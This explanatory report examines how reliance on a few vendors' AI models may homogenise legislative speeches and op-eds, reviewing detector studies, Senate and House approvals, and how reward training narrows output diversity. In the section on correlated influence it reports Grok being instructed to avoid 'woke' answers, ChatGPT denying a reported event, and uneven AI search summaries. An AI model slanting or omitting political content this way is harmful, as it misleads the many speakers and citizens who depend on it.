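# Monoculture effects when one company's AI model drafts much of a society's political speech

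## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Legislators, their staff and the people who lobby them now use AI to write some of their speeches, motions and letters. A few companies make the programs they use. If many politicians draft with the same program, fewer arguments may reach the public debate, and one company's product may push many speakers in the same direction at once. Researchers call this shared dependence a monoculture, a term from farming.

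Suppose a hundred legislators' offices each ask the same chatbot for a speech on the same housing bill. Every draft is competent, but most open with the price of a first home, give a few sound reasons for building more, and close with a call to balance growth against local character. Without the chatbot, a member who once ran a hostel would have begun with evictions, and one from a river district would have asked where the rainwater would go. Somebody might have proposed a tax on empty land, which the bill's sponsors had never considered.

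So the chamber can lose arguments, meaning reasons for or against the bill. It can also lose framings, meaning the aspects of an issue that texts put first, such as cost, rights, procedure or personal experience. And it can lose options, because members can't vote on an amendment that nobody thinks of.

Rare contributions are most at risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an office writing by itself has a 2 per cent chance of raising the rainwater problem. If a hundred offices write separately, the chance that at least one raises it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If all hundred instead use a chatbot that mentions rainwater in one draft out of a thousand, and nobody adds anything, the chance drops to about 10 per cent, although the typical speech has barely changed.

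The hundred drafts can also share faults. People who write separately tend to make different mistakes, which a colleague can often catch, but a mistake in a shared source turns up in everyone's work. Correlated influence is the term for a push in the same direction on many speakers because they share a source. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman report on AI in Westminster, gives examples of what such a source might spread. One is a factual error. Just after US forces had entered Venezuela in January 2026, ChatGPT told a Wired reporter that no invasion had taken place. Another is a political lean. Elon Musk's company xAI at one point instructed its model Grok to "avoid giving any answers that are woke". A source can also leave out an answer. Dunn found that Google displayed an AI summary for the search "Biden dementia" but none for "Trump dementia". Dunn adds that results of such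 queries vary, and a few observations cannot establish how common these faults are.

The case of the hundred offices is plausible. *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* (Hemingway, 2026) reports that the US Senate's Sergeant at Arms now supplies Microsoft's Copilot Chat at no cost to all hundred members and their staff, who can also have a licence for either Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT. The memo announcing this, published in full in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, lists drafting documents and preparing talking points among Copilot's uses. Access does not prove use, but *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (Ritchie and Baxter, 2026) reports The Economist's finding that detection software flagged as much as 20 per cent of what members said on the floor of Canada's House of Commons as AI-generated.

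### What decides the content of a draft

A language model is an AI system that writes text by repeatedly sampling the next word, or piece of a word, from a learned probability distribution. After "The shortage of homes in this", a model might give "country" a probability of 40 per cent, "city" 25 per cent, and thousands of other words much smaller probabilities. It picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two offices that type the same request therefore seldom get the same sentences, but because both draw from the same distribution, an argument that is likely to appear in one office's text is equally likely to appear in the other's.

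Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in their research review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, that predicting the next word in itself favours common patterns over unusual ones. This does not necessarily follow, because a model that exactly matched the frequencies in human writing would raise the rainwater problem as often as people do. A more likely source of narrowing is post-training, in which a model already trained on large text collections learns to give answers that raters or rules prefer. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning, a common method at this stage, makes models more coherent and better at following instructions but reduces the variety of their style and expression.

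The model usually also receives a system prompt before the user types anything. This contains standing instructions from the company or from the institution that bought the service. The line about "woke" answers came from a system prompt. A parliament's computing department could write another, for instance to keep every draft formal or to avoid naming individuals.

A model's default is what it writes, stresses or refuses when the user gives no instruction on that point. If an office asks for "a speech on the housing bill" without saying whether to open with cost or rights, the model's default determines the opening. That default may be an unintended by-product of what raters liked. A user can override any default with a sentence of instruction, but must first notice that there is a choice, and a fluent draft gives little reason to look for one.

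An AI product's name is a poor guide to whose defaults shape its drafts. A vendor is a company that trains a model or sells access to it, and one vendor's product may run on another's model. Microsoft announced in April 2026 that the version of its Copilot Chat for US government customers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (Jones, 2026, *Continuing our momentum*). A Senate aide who turned from Copilot to ChatGPT for a second opinion that month would have changed vendors but still been using an OpenAI model. From August, government users with the paid Copilot licence could select Anthropic's Claude models if their administrator allowed it, but users of basic Copilot Chat could not, according to the blog post *Anthropic models coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Government Community Cloud* (2026).

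The model behind a product can also change without the user choosing it. Microsoft describes a setting for customers in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association that lets administrators make Anthropic's models the standard ones for writing in Word. A parliament that turned it on would give all its members a new set of defaults, though the product name would stay the same.

### Monoculture

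In farming, monoculture means growing a single crop species in a field at a time. This makes planting and harvesting cheaper, but it also makes the whole crop vulnerable to the same disease. The usual cautionary example is American corn in 1970. Most of the hybrid seed that farmers planted that year carried one genetic trait, useful to breeders, and a new strain of fungus was extremely virulent on plants with that trait. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16 per cent of the national crop. It also points out that the epidemic lasted a single year, which doesn't fit well with its use as a warning of lasting ruin.

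Monoculture here means that many writers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) mathematically modeled cases where many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, and argued that this can do harm even without any equivalent of a crop blight. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) use the word more broadly, for systems that share components such as training data. The broader use suits political text better, since rival vendors may well train on much of the same public writing.

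Homogenisation, unlike monoculture, is a fall in the variety of texts or ideas across a group. It can happen even if each text is good by itself. Monoculture may cause it, but a chamber's speeches could stay varied if everyone used one model for very different purposes, and they can be uniform even when nobody uses AI.

Five years after the first paper, Raghavan returned to the subject with a philosopher and was less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn that a quick analogy with agriculture proves little, and conclude that several familiar objections to monoculture fail. Part of their defence depends on how hiring works. Even if every firm ranks job applicants with the same algorithm, they cannot all hire the top applicant, so most of them move down the list and give other applicants a chance.

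Speech has no such limit, because one member's use of an argument does not take it away from the other ninety-nine. Hedden and Raghavan note, however, that users of generative AI have to balance the "best" content against the need to differ from their competitors. In a parliament, the strength of that need probably depends on the speaker. A backbencher hoping for a headline has good reason to rewrite a draft that sounds like everyone else's, while a member putting the party's position on the record has little reason to do so.

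### Style, arguments, conclusions, decisions

Much of the disagreement over AI and political speech comes from treating several kinds of similarity as one, though evidence of one kind is not evidence of another. Speeches can be similar in style, arguments, or conclusions, and legislatures can be similar in what they decide.

Style is the easiest to hear. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, told Dunn that he sat through three hours of Commons speeches with the same telltale phrases before accusing colleagues of reading out text from ChatGPT. The giveaway was "I rise to speak", a formula from the US Congress that the chatbot puts into political speeches. But the phrase doesn't reveal a speaker's position, since a member can use it in a speech for or against the housing bill. AI-text detectors, classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, have the same limitation,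 so the Canadian figure doesn't show whether the flagged speeches had any reasoning in common. Two speeches can also make the same case without sharing a phrase.

To compare arguments, one has to compare their content. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) separate a text's main argument, the overall claim it defends, from its sub-arguments, the reasons and evidence offered for that claim. They collected essays that people had written for New York Times debates and had five models answer the same questions. Among human essays with the same main argument, 41 per cent of the sub-arguments had no close match in the other essays, compared with 9 per cent among the models' essays. People who agree often do so for different reasons, and a listener who is undecided about the housing bill would want to hear those reasons.

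Counting conclusions can hide a loss of variety in the arguments behind them. When Kim and colleagues asked the models for deliberately varied essays, 49.6 per cent of those on yes-or-no questions supported the proposition, almost the same as the human share of 49.7 per cent. A check for political balance alone would have found almost no difference, yet a typical model covered only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made. The balance is also an average over 97 debates, so it does not guarantee that both sides appeared in each one. Sourati and colleagues similarly distinguish between homogenisation of language, of perspective and of reasoning.

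Near-identical speeches might well leave votes unchanged, because votes depend on party discipline, constituents and bargains over other bills. The more plausible effect on decisions is indirect. If no draft contains the tax on empty land, members vote as they always would have, but on a bill that lacks it.

### From the model to the decision

A model can influence a law only if its influence passes from the model to a draft, then to the writer, the chamber, and finally a decision. It can stop at any of these steps. A model that usually produces similar drafts may produce a more varied one if the office gives it unusual material. The writer may throw the draft away, or may keep it and come to share the view it expresses. When the speech is delivered, few members may be in the chamber to hear it.

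Public discussion of this chain often merges three claims: that models' texts are alike, that people who use models become alike, and that legislatures have become alike. Comparisons of essays, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, bear only on the first claim. Testing the second requires an experiment in which some writers have a model and others do not. Testing the third requires records of debates from before and after the models arrived, and some way to rule out other causes.

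Politicians used ghostwriters and repeated their party's line long before AI existed. The baseline for AI-drafted speech therefore has to be those practices, not a legislature whose members all think independently.

The effect is large only if adoption is high, writers rely on few distinct models, and they do little rewriting. These three factors roughly multiply. If half of a chamber's speeches start as model drafts, half of those drafts come from one model, and half of the arguments in them survive editing, that model supplies about an eighth of the arguments the chamber hears. The true figure would be higher if the offices that rely on a model most also have no time to edit, which seems likely.

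A similar measure exists for access to jobs and education. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) uses the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea that a bottleneck is severe when it is both pervasive, meaning that it affects many people and opportunities, and strict, meaning that it is hard to get around. In political speech, pervasiveness corresponds to how widely the dominant model is adopted, and strictness to how little people rewrite its drafts. Experiments by Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that the number of models is not enough to look at on its own. In their tests, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, but sharing a model gave mixed results that depended heavily on how users adapted it.

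The US Senate is already close to meeting the condition of few models. Three products are approved for use there, and at least two of them use OpenAI's models. A list of licences doesn't show how much members and their staff draft with these products, or how much they change the drafts afterwards.

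## How much political speech is drafted by AI, and with whose models

Occasionally a slip shows that a politician's text came from a chatbot. In July 2026 Bill Oliver, a legislator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, was giving a speech on advocacy offices when he read out a chatbot's offer of "a more natural, flowing version of that section" and carried on, according to Beschizza (2026), in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*. That summer an aide to Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the US House of Representatives, submitted a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill with a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:" in its first line. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote when people noticed. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the story in *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a reprint of a Washington Post report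 for which journalists interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers.

Each slip is evidence of AI use in a single case, and Luna's also identifies the model. Slips can't establish the adoption share, which is the fraction of a body's text that a model drafted or heavily edited, so researchers estimate it with AI-text detectors. Their estimates range from about 2 per cent of written statements in the UK Parliament to about 22 per cent of longer remarks in Australia's. These estimates don't show which vendors' models were used, so that question needs other evidence.

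### Written statements and motions

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) covers the UK and Sweden and has the most open method of the studies. The researchers took 1,400 texts from each parliament, all from 2014 to 2020, before politicians had chatbots to write with. Google's Gemini summarised each text and then, in a new session, wrote a full text from the summary alone. This imitates a politician who types in a few key points and asks for a draft. For the UK, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote half of the AI versions.

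The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the AI versions. It has a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. A phrase that is commoner in the AI versions gets a positive weight, and one that is commoner in the originals gets a negative weight. To judge a new text, the program adds up the weights:

s = α + Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of a phrase, fᵢ records whether the phrase appears in the text, and α is a constant. If s is zero or more, the classifier labels the text as AI-written. "United Kingdom" raises s and "UK" lowers it, because people abbreviate the name more often than the models do. Anyone can look up which phrases led to a label, which matters if the label might embarrass a politician. On paragraphs that were not in its training data, the classifier was right 95 per cent of the time in English and 97 per cent in Swedish.

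Suvanto and colleagues ran the classifier on texts from 2021 to April 2026, both as whole texts and paragraph by paragraph. In the paragraph-level run, they counted a text if the classifier flagged at least one paragraph with high confidence.

| | UK | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text flagged, latest period | 2.1% (January–April 2026) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Whole text flagged, before chatbots | 0.1% (2021) | 0.03% (2021–22) |
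| At least one paragraph flagged, latest period | 15.5% | 9.4% |
| At least one paragraph flagged, before chatbots | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The figures from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 reflect false alarms. If the classifier's false-alarm rate has not changed, about 13 per cent of the UK texts and 8 to 9 per cent of the Swedish texts in 2026 really contained an AI paragraph. The UK false-alarm rate may be a little higher than 2.4 per cent, because the paragraph measure had already reached 3.5 per cent in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. A higher rate would lower the UK estimate by about one percentage point.

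Neither measure gives the share of political text written by AI. The paragraph measure counts a text if even one paragraph is flagged as AI, and the average UK text has about twelve paragraphs. If each flagged text had only one AI paragraph, AI would account for little more than 1 per cent of all paragraphs. The whole-text measure can miss a text that is one-third AI. The published rates and totals also imply that its 2.1 per cent figure for the UK represents only about seven texts out of some 330, so the increase from 0.2 per cent in 2025 could come from a single department changing its habits. The paragraph measure is better evidence of a trend because its latest figure is based on about fifty flagged UK texts and it has risen every year since 2021.

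The two countries' texts are also of different kinds. The Swedish texts are motions, which members of parliament submit as proposals. The UK texts are written statements from Hansard, the official record, which ministers normally use to announce or report something on the government's behalf. In its press release *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, Chalmers University of Technology calls both kinds motions. In one human-written UK sample, the speaker is "happy to report that all UK objectives for this meeting were achieved", which is not how a backbencher talks. Civil servants probably draft most such statements. The UK figures therefore describe government announcements and provide little evidence about the arguments ordinary members make in debate.

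The Swedish figures are more relevant to the worry about lost policy options, because members use motions to make proposals. The share of motions with at least one AI paragraph rose from 1.7 per cent in 2022–23 to 4.1, 8.0 and then 9.4 per cent. Chalmers says the latest figure represents around 300 motions and that the researchers found no significant differences between parties. The study excluded texts under 2,000 characters, more than half of the Swedish total, so these rates apply only to longer motions.

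### Speeches

Estimates for spoken debate are higher. The Economist ran remarks of more than 100 words from Hansard through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. *Should MPs be using AI in the House of Commons?* (Wilson, 2026) puts the flagged share at close to 22 per cent in Australia, slightly above the Canadian figure from late 2025. *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (Smith, 2026) gives about a tenth for the UK's House of Commons and a higher share for the House of Lords. The test left out shorter remarks, which members mostly improvise, so AI's share of everything said may be somewhat lower.

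Politicians probably vary widely in how much they use AI. The Conservative MP Sandra Cobena told the Canadian Press that "everybody's using artificial intelligence", while the Liberal Greg Fergus, a self-described "analog man", sees no use for it in debate. AI could draft 20 per cent of a chamber's speech if every member took a fifth of each speech from a chatbot, or if a fifth of the members read out only chatbot text. The second case would preserve most of the variety in the chamber's speech.

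Smith, a journalist who covers the Canadian Parliament, doubts the figure. Canadian MPs read out talking points from their leaders' offices and speeches written by civil servants, and Smith suspects that a detector might mistake this rote prose for AI writing. If so, it should also flag speeches from before ChatGPT, which were just as rote. Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, tested this on the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, by running 300 older contributions and 300 newer ones, matched by length and type of business, through Pangram. Pangram flagged none of the older ones and 43 of the newer ones as wholly or partly AI-written. The rate among the newer ones rose from 1 per cent in 2024–25 to 15 per cent in early 2026 and 27 per cent in the months after the 2026 election.

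Allen did not choose the samples to represent all debate, and Pangram cannot check Welsh, so the 27 per cent figure does not measure how much of all Senedd speech is drafted with AI. But Pangram raised no false alarms in 300 samples, so dull human prose alone is unlikely to explain the later figures. The flagged contributions came from all the major parties and included ministers' prepared replies.

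In Mexico, Sergio Bárcena of the university Tec de Monterrey first surveyed advisers at Mexico City's Congress. AI use was already common, especially among younger advisers, mostly for tasks such as summarising. Legislators seemed unlikely to admit using AI, so his team searched federal and local speeches for traces of a chatbot's style: lists that run "first, second, third", sentences built on "not only… but", and favourite words such as "strengthen". These traces were markedly more common from September 2024 onward than in speeches from 2021 (TecScience, *ChatGPT in Mexican Congress*).

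This is weaker evidence than the classifier studies, and it gives no adoption share. People use all of these phrases without AI, and may use them more after reading them in AI text. A newly elected federal Congress also took its seats in September 2024, so part of the rise may reflect new speakers. *how does congressmember use ai*, a LessWrong post that tracks similar marker words in the US Congress over ten years, acknowledges that a rise in the words does not prove a rise in AI use.

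### Opinion pages

Much political argument reaches legislators through newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check about 45,000 opinion articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The share it flagged as wholly or partly AI-written rose from 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 3.4 per cent in 2025. Two of the researchers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote Pangram's technical report, but readers don't have to trust them to see that the false-alarm rate is low, because Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 articles written before ChatGPT existed.

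AI use was concentrated in guest opinion pieces, which papers run to bring in outside voices. The rate was below 0.5 per cent for regular columnists and highest for political figures, executives and scientists, many of whom used AI for every piece they published in these papers. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion articles but only 0.7 per cent of the same papers' news articles.

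A year later, Pangram labelled 10 of 310 guest columns in the same three papers as at least 80 per cent AI (Albergotti, 2026, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*). According to a longer extract on the blog beSpacific (2026), another 40 were partly AI-written, bringing the total to 16 per cent. That is about five times the 2025 rate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Albergotti counted only guest columns and Pangram has changed. AI News Audit (2026), the website where Russell and colleagues update their data, moved to a newer version of the detector in June 2026 and rescored all the articles.

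AI often drafts what a ghostwriter would otherwise have written. Junior staff and public relations firms have long ghostwritten famous people's articles, as Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) points out. Such an article may be no less authentic when AI drafts it instead. But across a newspaper, a few models replace many ghostwriters with different habits.

### What detectors miss

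AI detectors classify wording and can't identify who thought of an argument. In August 2026, Pangram scored two guest columns as 100 per cent AI, though their writers described quite different uses of it. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller, whose column attacked the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market, said, "I write everything using AI now". The Journal's opinion editor defended the piece, saying that what matters is whether it contains the author's original argument. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, said the other column came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT only to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. Schnell, who grew up in Venezuela, also cited evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

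If both accounts are right, these columns may have lost variety in style but little in argument. Detectors miss the reverse case, in which AI supplies the arguments and a person writes the text. An aide can ask a chatbot for ten reasons to oppose a bill, choose three and write them up in their own words, and a detector will correctly report that a person wrote the text. The adoption figures therefore leave out the kind of use that matters most to anyone worried about narrower arguments.

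Editing can also hide a model's wording. Suvanto and colleagues tested an AI-written passage that scored 13.6 on a classifier that labels text as AI-written if it scores above zero. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" lowered the score to 8.8, and swapping in several more synonyms lowered it to 2.9, which was still flagged. When they asked Gemini to make the passage sound more human, some of its versions scored about −0.3 and passed as human, though they were much shorter. The test used only one passage, but it suggests that detectors catch AI text that people paste in with light changes and miss text that they restructure.

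AI use is harder to check in legislation itself. Dunn reports, citing an unnamed official involved in bringing AI into government, that text from a language model has entered a UK act of Parliament. Dunn does not identify the act, so outsiders cannot tell whether the text is a definition that courts will rely on or a stock phrase. A detector would be little help in finding it, because detectors make more mistakes with short passages, and a line of statute is short and formulaic whoever writes it.

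These detectors also don't identify which model was used. The UK and Swedish classifier was trained on Gemini and GPT texts as a single class, and it labels text only as "human" or "AI". Pangram, as Russell and colleagues used it, gave a score and one of three labels: human-written, mixed or AI-generated. An adoption share of 20 per cent could therefore reflect the use of one model or of several.

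### Whose models

Official approvals give some idea of which models congressional staff can use. Before March 2026, Senate staff could use chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. The Senate then approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, the first chatbots cleared for official Senate data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Copilot starts with an advantage because it is already part of the Senate's Microsoft system and may appear as a sidebar in Word, according to 404 Media's copy of the approval memo. The House has cleared the same three products and Anthropic's Claude.

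The House also bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025. About half are now in use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and the House has extended the deal. Nobody has reported how many speeches House users write with Copilot. It will not write criticism of parties or politicians, so they probably use rival products for some of the most political drafting.

Staff describe using models from several companies. Luna prefers Grok, but the aide who pasted in the amendment summary prefers Claude. A former senior House staffer's office subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude and let people use them freely. Another aide loaded years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account, which a count of official licences would not include. These are a few accounts from a few dozen interviews, but they don't suggest that one company dominates the House.

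Some pressures favour companies whose tools are already in use. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that helps legislatures use technology, told a House subcommittee in 2026 that approval of a new tool often takes more than a year and that some applications never get a formal answer (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Microsoft delivers the House's official AI training. Wilson proposed funding for Congress's support agencies to test at least two platforms side by side before committing to one. Slow approval can also work against these companies if staff give up waiting and use their own accounts.

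How much an office relies on AI depends on its staff and its rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office permits staff to use AI to streamline work but not for final products such as floor speeches, and it holds unannounced checks. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, uses AI for almost everything, including speeches and bills. The national figures may therefore understate reliance in small legislatures, where members have no researcher to add what a chatbot leaves out.

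A count of products can also overstate how much choice there is, because products from different sellers may share a model, as Copilot and ChatGPT do. Dunn points out that the models behind the products used in Britain all come from the US and China.

### How large one vendor's share could be

The "one company" premise depends on how much political speech AI drafts and how much of that comes from one vendor's models. As a rough calculation, if AI drafts 10 per cent of a chamber's words, close to The Economist's figure for the House of Commons, and one vendor's models produce 60 per cent of those, the vendor supplies 6 per cent of the chamber's words (0.10 × 0.60). The 60 per cent is a guess, because no one has measured it. If a third of the vendor's words came through another company's product, counting by product would give the vendor only 4 per cent. The 6 per cent needs little further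 reduction for rewriting, because detectors examine the finished text.

On present evidence, no single company's model drafts much of any society's political speech. "Much" has no agreed threshold, but a quarter seems a low bar. A vendor whose models wrote 60 per cent of AI drafts would supply a quarter of all words only if AI drafted about 42 per cent of them, and half only if AI drafted 83 per cent. At Australia's 22 per cent, even a vendor with no competitors would fall short of a quarter. At the 27 per cent found in the latest Welsh sample, a vendor would reach a quarter only if its models wrote more than nine-tenths of the flagged speech. Opinion pages fall even further below a quarter, and nobody has comparable figures for most of what citizens and lobbyists write to their representatives.

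That could change quickly, judging by the Welsh and Swedish trends, and a vendor can matter with less than a quarter of the words. The House of Commons has 650 members, so 6 per cent of its words is as much as 39 average MPs say. No human speechwriter has ever drafted for that many members at once, across party lines. The share could be several times higher in debates where most members have no firm view and little time to prepare.

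## Why different users get similar drafts

A vendor that supplies 6 per cent of a chamber's words can push its users in one direction only if their drafts are similar. Short requests make similar drafts likely. An office that types "write a speech on the housing bill" gives the model no information about its district or its member's past. If the system prompt is also the same, the office's draft comes from the same probability distribution as the draft of any other office that makes the same request.

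The probabilities a model assigns to words also determine how likely it is to make a given argument. The probability of a draft is the product of the probabilities of its words, each calculated from the words before it. For example, the chance that a draft on housing opens with the price of a first home is the sum of the probabilities of all the drafts that open that way. If that chance is 40 per cent, about forty in a hundred offices will get this opening, and no office can tell from its own draft that others have it too.

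### How reward training sharpens the distribution

Suppose that, before post-training, a model leads with the price of a first home in 40 per cent of drafts, building jobs in 30 per cent, evictions in 20 per cent and rainwater in 10 per cent. During post-training, its developers ask raters to compare pairs of answers, and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer the raters would choose. The reward model gives each new answer a score, called the reward, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on average.

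Rewards alone would drive the model towards whichever answer scores best, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the old distribution. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

where the sum runs over all possible answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That requires reward − β × ln(new/old) to be the same for every answer, and solving for the new probability gives the standard formula:

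new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The ∝ sign means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. With β at 0.5 and invented rewards, the results for the four arguments are as follows.

| Lead argument | Old probability | Reward | Old × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a first home | 0.40 | 1 | 2.96 | 0.67 |
| Building jobs | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
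| Evictions | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Rainwater | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Before training, four times as many drafts led with the price of a first home as with rainwater. After training, about thirty times as many did. Leading with jobs earned the same reward as leading with evictions, so the ratio between those drafts stayed at three to two, but both kinds became less common relative to drafts that led with the price of a first home.

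The effective number of arguments summarises such a distribution in one figure, the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each argument's probability. It is 4 when four arguments are equally likely and 1 when one argument is certain. In the example it falls from 3.6 to 2.5. That fall understates the effect on the rarest argument. If ten offices each take one draft, the chance that at least one leads with rainwater drops from 65 per cent to about 20 per cent.

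A weaker penalty makes the peak higher. With β at 0.25, the price of a first home would lead 85 per cent of drafts and rainwater 0.4 per cent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few answers, which researchers call mode collapse, to the first half of the objective, maximising average reward. The penalty only counteracts that pressure. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that, with the penalty, every answer that was possible before training remains possible. The rainwater speech therefore remains possible, but an office would have to request 44 drafts on average to get one.

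The formula covers only the stages that train on preferences or rewards. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and researchers disagree about which stage reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training then reduced it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the answer depends on the training data. They studied Olmo 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes a copy of the model from every stage. One version, fine-tuned on examples written by two other models, lost 62 per cent of its variety during fine-tuning and little afterwards. Another version, fine-tuned on examples from more sources, lost 38 per cent during fine-tuning and another 23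 percentage points in preference training.

A third group of Olmo models skipped both stages and learned only from rewards for things like correct mathematics and working code. They kept 93 per cent of their variety on average, so reward training need not narrow a model much. The conventional versions lost far more, with sixteen answers to the same request amounting to about 1.8 distinct ones, down from 3.4 before post-training. On one set of questions about contested values, the version trained on two models' examples lost 78 per cent of its variety, more than on most other tasks. That is a bad sign for political drafting, though the measure compares the meaning of whole answers and does not count the arguments in them.

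Whether training makes drafts more or less varied depends on what raters like, because the formula does not favour common arguments for being common. If the raters in the housing example had the opposite taste, giving rainwater a reward of 1 and the price of a first home a reward of 0, training would spread the drafts more evenly and the effective number would rise to 3.9.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

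Raters seem to prefer typical answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a public data set in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. They used two models without post-training to calculate how probable, and so how typical, each answer's wording was. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

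To see what this does, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into true quality and a bonus for typicality, α × ln(old probability). Substituting this into the standard formula gives

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Any positive α raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1, which favours whatever was already common. Suppose raters consider all four housing arguments equally good and α equals β. The formula then squares the old probabilities, which become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 after scaling. The effective number falls from 3.6 to 2.9, even though nobody thought the rainwater argument was worse. Typicality breaks ties, and ties are common in political argument because people can reasonably disagree about which of several sound reasons should come first.

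Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other. These values show the direction of the bias but not how much any vendor's model has sharpened, because that also depends on the vendor's β and on how its reward model scales the ratings.

Their remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask the model for five answers, each with an estimate of its probability. A request for one joke about coffee typically gets the most typical joke, but a request for a range of jokes typically gets a varied list. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models can often describe a spread of answers that they fail to produce when asked for one answer at a time. In one of the paper's tests, which called for a spread of digits, a model answered 3 in 94.5 per cent of 200 runs.

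Verbalized Sampling recovered much of the lost variety. On a poetry task, an open 70-billion-parameter model scored 45.4 for diversity before post-training. After preference training, it scored 10.8 when asked directly, or 23.8 per cent of its original score. With Verbalized Sampling, it kept 66.8 per cent of that score. Across several commercial and open models, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did.

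Much of this gain may come from asking for several answers. Human judges rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 when the user asked for five jokes, and 3.01 when the user also asked for probabilities. The gap was larger for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o on simple factual questions with many right answers. Asking for all the right answers produced about 93 per cent of them within the first hundred answers, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt produced 78 per cent. Both methods require a user who wants more than one draft, and a speechwriter with only an hour may not want to read five.

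### Do rival models give the same answers?

Everything so far concerns within-model repetition, where one model gives similar answers to the same request. If rival models tended to produce different arguments, a chamber whose offices used several vendors would still hear a range of them. Cross-model convergence, where models from different vendors give similar answers, would remove much of that variety.

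The best-known evidence of this similarity comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per model to each. A program converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models also used the same phrases. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

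The example that drew the most attention was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one of answers comparing time to a river and a smaller one of answers comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results, partly with data that Jiang's team shared. Their main objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* compared its scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, so they will score far higher than that even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as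 a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them passed the 0.8 mark, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program sorted the ideas.

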